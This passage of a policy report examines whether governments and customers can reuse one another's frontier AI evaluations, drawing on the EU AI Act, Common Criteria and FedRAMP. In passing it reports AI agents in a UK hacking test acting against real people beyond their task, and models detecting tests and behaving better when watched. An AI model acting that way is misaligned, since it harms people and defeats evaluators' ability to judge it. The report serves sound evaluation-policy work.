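Under the European Union's AI Act, some high-risk AI systems, such as those in certain medical devices, need approval from an independent assessor called a notified body before they go on sale. Article 39 allows an assessor outside the EU to do this work if its country has an agreement with the EU and the assessor meets the Act's standards or ensures equivalent compliance. The article has applied since August 2, 2025, but the main duties for high-risk systems had not taken effect by early December 2026.

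Article 39 lets a foreign assessor apply the EU's requirements, but it does not make the EU accept a test that another government designed for its own purposes, such as the one in the British report on GPT-6.2 Astra. General-purpose models also come under a different part of the Act, which does not use notified bodies. Their developers have had duties under that part since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

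Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they are meeting those duties. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. A company that signs it agrees to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, test such a model. The company may skip the outside test if it has looked for qualified evaluators, including through a public call, and found none, or if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process.

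The second exception lets a company reuse an earlier model's result for a new model, but it does not cover reuse between governments. The conditions are strict. For instance, the new model must not score higher than the earlier one on relevant simple tests, and the company must know enough about the earlier model to compare the two. The exception will mostly help companies that release a modest update to their own model.

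The code could indirectly make results easier to share. As NAAIMES notes, it requires tests to be reproducible and to hold up under real-world conditions as well as in the laboratory. A test that meets those standards gives another government more to check. But the code binds only the companies that sign it, so no government has to accept the results.

### An older agreement, and why its members narrowed it

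Governments have experience accepting one another's technical tests automatically. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, about 30 countries accept security certificates for products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. The Common Criteria are an international standard for describing and testing a product's security. Some members, including the US, Germany, France, Japan and South Korea, issue certificates, while others, such as Finland and Israel, only accept them.

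A company that wants a certificate pays a licensed laboratory to test its product. A national certification body oversees the laboratory and issues the certificate, which the other members treat much like one of their own. Members periodically examine each other's certification bodies to make sure this trust is justified. As with 3PAOs, companies pay the laboratories that assess them, but a government body checks the laboratories' work before anyone abroad relies on it.

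Until 2014, members accepted evaluations up to the fourth of seven assurance levels, which describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure the product is. Since the 2014 revision, members have had to accept a certificate in full only if the laboratory tested the product against a collaborative protection profile. This is a set of requirements and tests that countries and companies have agreed on for that type of product. Without such a profile, members generally have to accept an evaluation only up to the second level. For example, if a German laboratory evaluates a firewall at the fourth level without a profile, the US has to accept only the work covered by the first two levels.

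The members wanted comparable, reproducible results at a reasonable cost. At the higher levels, results depended heavily on the individual laboratory's judgment, and companies largely wrote the security claims that laboratories tested their products against. Two firewalls could hold certificates at the same level after quite different tests. The members limited automatic acceptance to work that different laboratories could be expected to do in the same way, rather than inspecting each other's laboratories more strictly.

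The AI institutes had the same difficulty when they got three different reading scores from one model. Their 2026 guidance is a step toward common methods but is much looser than a protection profile, which specifies what to test for a particular kind of product.

The arrangement also lets a country refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with its laws, and in particular if the product will protect classified information. Accepting a certificate doesn't oblige a government to buy the product. The exception for sensitive uses would matter far more for AI than for firewalls, because the tests that governments have worked hardest to share concern hacking and biological weapons, and these are the areas where they are least likely to accept another country's judgment in place of their own.

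## Could many governments and customers rely on one verified AI evaluation?

Many governments and customers could use the measurements from one good AI evaluation, but few could adopt its conclusion. They worry about different dangers, and they often use a different version of the model than the evaluator tested. FedRAMP has faced both problems with cloud services. AI models change faster than cloud services and, unlike them, can behave differently during an assessment.

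### Why share an evaluation

The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). If governments each tried to test every new model, they would compete for the same few virologists and hacking experts, and most would end up with weak teams.

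Time with an unreleased model is scarce too. SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological risks, had access to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026. OpenAI could hardly have given every interested government its own week before the release. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites research showing that people from the Global South are consistently underrepresented among evaluators. Many countries would realistically have no evaluation unless they relied on someone else's.

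Some test material is itself dangerous. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide, points out that a test of whether a model can help make a weapon may need detailed questions and answers about making one. Every extra copy could leak, and a leak would also spoil the test for later models.

Running the tests can also be dangerous. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It then restricted the agents' internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If ten governments ran such tests separately, each would need its own precautions, and some would probably get them wrong.

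Developers would save money too. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School warns that without a common reporting format, a developer could end up preparing five different packages for regulators. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD's AI observatory, expects standardized evaluations to help new companies enter the market. That is plausible, since small developers have less revenue to cover evaluation costs.

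### Why keep evaluations separate

Dangers and laws differ between countries. The government of a country with a large poultry industry may worry about animal diseases that a test of human pathogens doesn't cover. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should not transfer automatically to another jurisdiction, group of users or workflow, because a system's risk depends on all of these.

National security agencies also keep much of their testing secret, and another country can't judge a result without knowing what the test was. In May 2026, CAISI, the American testing center, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let evaluators from across the US government take part through the TRAINS Taskforce (Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*). The taskforce had not disclosed which benchmarks it would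 use, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

Politics can cut off a shared evaluator's access at short notice. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which cites Politico. The administration had reversed the request by October 11, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites the Telegraph. A third country that depended on British tests could have lost its early warning for reasons unrelated to the tests' quality.

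An evaluator can also stop work for its own reasons. UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the August incident and could not resume most of its evaluation work until around the start of October. If other governments had relied on it alone, they would have had to wait too.

### The price of a shared mistake

Suppose an evaluation has a 10% chance of missing a real danger. If everyone relies on that one evaluation, there is a 10% chance that everyone misses the danger. If there were three evaluations, each with the same 10% chance of missing it and with independent errors, the chance that all three would miss it is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

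Evaluators rarely make their mistakes independently, however. Let k be the number of evaluations and b the share of misses that come from causes common to all of them. The chance that all k miss the danger is then roughly

bp + ((1 − b)p)^k

The term bp is the chance that a common cause makes every evaluator miss the danger. The other term is the chance that each evaluator misses it for a separate reason. With p = 0.1, k = 3 and b = 0.3, the result is 0.03 + 0.07³, or about 0.03. That is about a third of the risk with one evaluation, but about 30 times the risk with three independent ones. Safety engineers use similar formulas for backup equipment, such as two pumps that share a power supply.

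| Share of misses with a common cause (b) | One evaluation | Two | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 6.2% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Unless b is very small, the second evaluation brings most of the benefit and the tenth brings almost none. After two or three, it makes more sense to reduce b by choosing evaluators who use different methods and questions.

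Several likely causes could lead different evaluators to make the same mistake. A developer may give them all the same unrepresentative version of the model. Evaluators may also share test questions. OpenAI, for example, checks its models with 350 virology questions from SecureBio, so a flaw in those questions could mislead both organizations. Kalkar and colleagues also cite a warning that evaluators and developers move in the same circles and think alike about AI risks, which could produce a "monoculture" in which they overlook the same things.

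The formula assumes that all evaluations are equally good and that a common cause misleads all of them, though a real one might mislead only two out of three. Nobody has measured p or b for AI evaluations, so the numbers here are only illustrative. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which become more likely with each added evaluator. If each of three evaluators independently has a 5% chance of reporting a danger that isn't there, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

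Another assumption is that an evaluator who finds the danger will tell the others. If three governments test a model separately and keep their results secret, each still has a 10% chance of missing the danger, so they lose much of the benefit of testing more than once.

Extra evaluations also help little if there are too few experts to do each one carefully. With b at 0.3, three hurried evaluations that each miss 30% of dangers would all miss a given danger about 9.9% of the time, nearly the same as the 10% missed by one careful evaluation. Governments would do better to support two or three strong evaluators and share their findings. According to Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026), the EU already emphasizes multiple independent verifications.

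### Six conditions from the cloud record

The experience of agencies and defense contractors suggests six conditions for relying on someone else's assessment.

| Condition | Experience with cloud services |
|---|---|
| The thing tested is the thing used | A provider may add a feature that the assessment never covered |
| The test answers the relying party's question | Readable file names were harmless to the farm agency but not to the health agency |
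| The relying party can inspect the evidence | Agencies can read FedRAMP packages, but small contractors can hardly judge theirs |
| The assessor is competent and independent | FedRAMP recognizes the assessors, but cloud providers pay them |
| Someone keeps the result current | Providers send regular reports, which some officials could not show they had read |
| Someone owns the residual risk | An agency official signs for it, while nobody signs for an equivalent service |

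AI evaluations currently have trouble with all six.

### The model tested and the model used

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes one of the better-documented outside evaluations of 2026. SecureBio tested several checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its limited release on June 26. It published results for the one it was told was representative of the launch version, a description outside readers have to trust.

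On August 6, OpenAI released a different model under the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that everyday ChatGPT chats switched to the August version, while OpenAI's coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July one. Two employees of the same company could therefore be using different models that were both called "GPT-5.6 Sol". SecureBio's findings may have remained broadly valid, because OpenAI gave both versions the same "High" rating for biological and chemical capability, but OpenAI rated the August version only after running its own tests on it.

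Safeguards can change an evaluation's result more than a new model version does. SecureBio asked the model to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening tools DNA sellers use. A "railfree" variant, which lacked the outside filters and the trained refusals, got past one commercial tool in the large majority of attempts, though by a method that would be inconvenient in practice. The launch candidate refused the task outright. Both results are useful, but a government that received only one could badly misjudge the model.

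Even the released product may respond differently to different customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company trained the model to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A test from an ordinary account may not show how the model would respond to those users.

Results also depend on the tools and prompts used. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and separately listed its scores on three knowledge tests without Codex. OpenAI calls its own capability results a lower bound, because better prompts, longer runs or different software could reveal more capability. It is therefore much safer to reuse a finding that a model can do something dangerous than a finding that it can't. A demonstration is enough to establish a capability, but a better-equipped attacker could prove a negative finding wrong.

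An AI model may also recognize a test and behave better, whereas a server's missing patches stay missing during a 3PAO's assessment. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research in which a model engaged in more covert behavior when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less when they introduced reasoning about being evaluated. A reassuring result may therefore describe only how the model behaves when tested, and every evaluator could get the same result.

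*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy. Its software measures how easily models can detect that a particular test is a test, and it works with any evaluation built for Inspect, a widely used testing framework. Evaluators could publish that measurement beside each score. A foreign government could then judge how cautiously to treat a good score, though the measurement would not show how the model behaves in real use.

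### The question a test answers

OpenAI ran its August capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to find the most the model could do. It ran its safety tests at the lowest effort setting because most people use that one. Both choices make sense, but a customer who always uses the maximum setting can't assume the safety scores apply.

The choice of what to test needs the same care. According to Axios, one lesson from Europe is to start with a specific threat, such as a biological weapon, and then measure how much AI adds to what an attacker could already do. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on SecureBio's knowledge tests than any of the human experts who answered the same questions. That is alarming, but a government cannot tell from a high test score how many more people could now carry out an attack.

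### Evidence and evaluators

Evaluation reports vary too much to compare easily. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) found little consistency in the details developers and government institutes gave about tests of dangerous capabilities, although developers cited the results to support important claims about risk.

Reports also need to include the margin of error. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its likely score on similar questions ranges from 74% to 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers may not be better.

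ISED suggests separate levels of detail about hazardous evidence for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. SecureBio withholds hazardous material from its public reports and states whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions. It also keeps some tasks private so that it can notice if a model does suspiciously well on the tasks it has shared. A foreign government without access to that private material would have to trust SecureBio more than an agency has to trust a 3PAO, because the agency can read the 3PAO's full report.

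SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard that a group of evaluators wrote for themselves. SecureBio sometimes takes money from companies to cover its costs, but the payment never depends on the results, and it does not let developers hide unfavorable findings. These are good rules, but OpenAI still decided whether to give SecureBio access, and an evaluator that wants to see the next model has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

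In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with privileges similar to employees'. This should give evaluators much better evidence, but it may also make them more dependent on the companies. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings have already begun. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights before the work starts, so that a company can't cut off an evaluator who finds something worrying. It also warns against giving the company too much control over the evaluator's notes.

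### Keeping results current

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol by late June. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August and introduced GPT-6 Sol on September 22. A yearly 3PAO assessment, already too slow for some cloud risks, would have missed most of these changes.

Repeating the full evaluation every time a system is updated would use up the scarce expert time that sharing is supposed to save. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) instead proposes that software monitor some things continuously, evaluators test others at set intervals, and only changes that affect the system's purpose, risk or performance require a formal reassessment. FedRAMP already sorts changes to cloud services in much the same way. But a small change to a model's training can have effects its developer did not expect, so it would be sensible to repeat a short set of tests after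 every update.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

An AI developer usually decides whether its model's risk is acceptable, a decision that FedRAMP leaves to an agency official. OpenAI classified the August GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" for biology and decided that its own safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently, but an attack would harm people who had never agreed to that risk.

New laws only partly change this. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Illinois will require large developers to have their catastrophic risks independently audited every year from 2028. A California law of September 2026 lets the state recognize qualified evaluators but does not require any developer to use one. A federal discussion draft would shield licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. That protection might attract more evaluators, but it would leave those who rely on an evaluation with little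 recourse if the evaluator was careless. A government can learn about a risk from an audit, but the developer still decides what to do about it unless someone else has the power to act.

### One biological evaluation and five readers

Suppose SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol went to UK AISI, CAISI, the EU's AI Office, a hospital, and the machine shop that makes aircraft parts for the Navy. All five would receive the same findings, including those from a later test of the released model's safeguards. In that test, the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts and answered 99% of safe ones correctly. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

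| Reader | Could reuse | Would have to do or redo |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | The knowledge scores and the DNA-screening result | Attack the safeguards with its own methods, try its private questions and check later versions |
| CAISI | The same results | Test against classified threats, using a version with reduced safeguards |
| EU AI Office | The report, as evidence from an outside evaluator | Confirm that it covers the version sold in Europe, get evidence on other risks and apply the AI Act |
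| Hospital | The 99% result, as a sign that the model rarely blocks harmless biology questions | Test medical accuracy on its own kinds of cases, with its own settings and records |
| Machine shop | Almost nothing | Check the cloud service's security status and test the model on machining work |

UK AISI and CAISI would gain the most. SecureBio has already written expert questions and compared the model with human specialists, which is slow work. Neither institute needs to repeat all of it to establish that the model has extensive knowledge of biology. Each should still run a few of SecureBio's tests itself, because one wrong setting could lead them both to a wrong conclusion, as the 2024 pilot with Llama showed. They would do better to put their remaining effort into different tests, which would lower b and help answer their own questions.

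The AI Office must instead decide whether the developer has met its duties in Europe. It does not need to rerun a competent evaluation, but SecureBio's report covers biology, so the office would need other evidence about hacking and loss of control. It would also want to know whether OpenAI had done anything about the 66% refusal rate.

The hospital can leave bioweapons to governments. It needs to know whether the model will give a doctor wrong advice, and SecureBio did not test that. OpenAI's scores are a better starting point. On a test of work for clinicians, the August version scored 54.0 out of 100, up from 38.4 for an earlier ChatGPT model. OpenAI also reported that the August version made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. But neither figure measures how often the model would make mistakes with this hospital's patients, and OpenAI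 is evaluating a product it sells.

The evaluation is mostly irrelevant to the machine shop. If the cloud service is authorized or equivalent, the shop should test whether the model misreads dimensions or follows hostile instructions hidden in a supplier's document. SecureBio's work would be much more useful to a contractor developing vaccines for the military.

### Proposals for reusable assurance

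*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they get more access and examine the whole company as well as its models. At the fourth and highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out audits at the third or fourth level. The paper also proposes that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding.

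A foreign government could use the levels to see how thoroughly a conclusion had been checked. But buyers could mistake them for grades of safety, as they could with Common Criteria levels and FedRAMP classes. If auditors examined a model very thoroughly and concluded that it was dangerous, that conclusion would have a high assurance level.

Other proposals concern what an evaluation report should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* provides a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three developers' reports from spring 2025. Christoph wants a short list of minimum contents, including the model version, the evaluator's access, the methods used to get the best performance from the model, and the statistical tests. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide for itself whether an evaluation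 met its standard. Christoph expects this to work without full mutual recognition, in which each country would accept the other's conclusions.

This proposal is the most practical because governments could adopt it without agreeing on what counts as safe. But an evaluator can fill in every box and still use a bad test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviewed 52 studies of good evaluation practice, found an unresolved conflict between standardizing evaluations and fitting them to their purpose. ISED also warns that overly rigid formats could encourage gaming.

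Several groups have proposed ways to accredit evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body to oversee auditors, modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them through industry fees and assign them to companies. Developers would then not choose their own auditors, as cloud providers still do under FedRAMP. But the fees would be voluntary, so the developers that most needed a strict auditor could stay out. Other governments might also hesitate to rely on auditors chosen by a US agency, especially after the White House's request in September.

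Kalkar and colleagues criticize the field more broadly for serving developers and focusing on catastrophes, while hospitals, employers and the public need evidence about ordinary use. Their criticism is fair, as the hospital's position shows. But sharing evaluations makes the most sense for catastrophic risks, because a model that helps someone create a pandemic threatens every country. Ordinary harms depend much more on who uses the model and how, so evaluations of them are harder to reuse.

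### Shared evidence or a strict pass mark

Under FedRAMP, agencies share evidence but make separate decisions. This arrangement suits the five readers well because they need different things from the same report. But busy officials may sign without reading, as the Defense Department's inspector general found with five military systems. A hospital manager is even less likely to read 100 pages on virology carefully.

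The Defense Department's strict pass mark for equivalent services is simpler for customers to check, but AI models seldom pass evaluations perfectly. If the rule required a model to refuse every high-risk biological prompt, perhaps no useful model would qualify. If it required a model to refuse 90% of them, whoever set that threshold would be accepting the risk from the other 10%, even if no one formally signed for it.

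A strict pass mark also gives developers a reason to train for the test. They could raise the refusal rate on familiar prompts without making the model much harder to misuse. A model that can detect when it is being tested might also pass without having improved.

Still, leaving each customer to decide separately would be a poor way to handle the risk of biological weapons. The hospital has no right to accept that risk for the public, just as the machine shop can't accept for the Navy the risk that a foreign spy will steal the drawings. For such dangers, a public authority in each country should set minimum requirements, drawing on shared evaluations, and a named official should have to justify any exception. Customers would then decide which risks to accept in their own use, such as a wrong diagnosis or a badly machined part.
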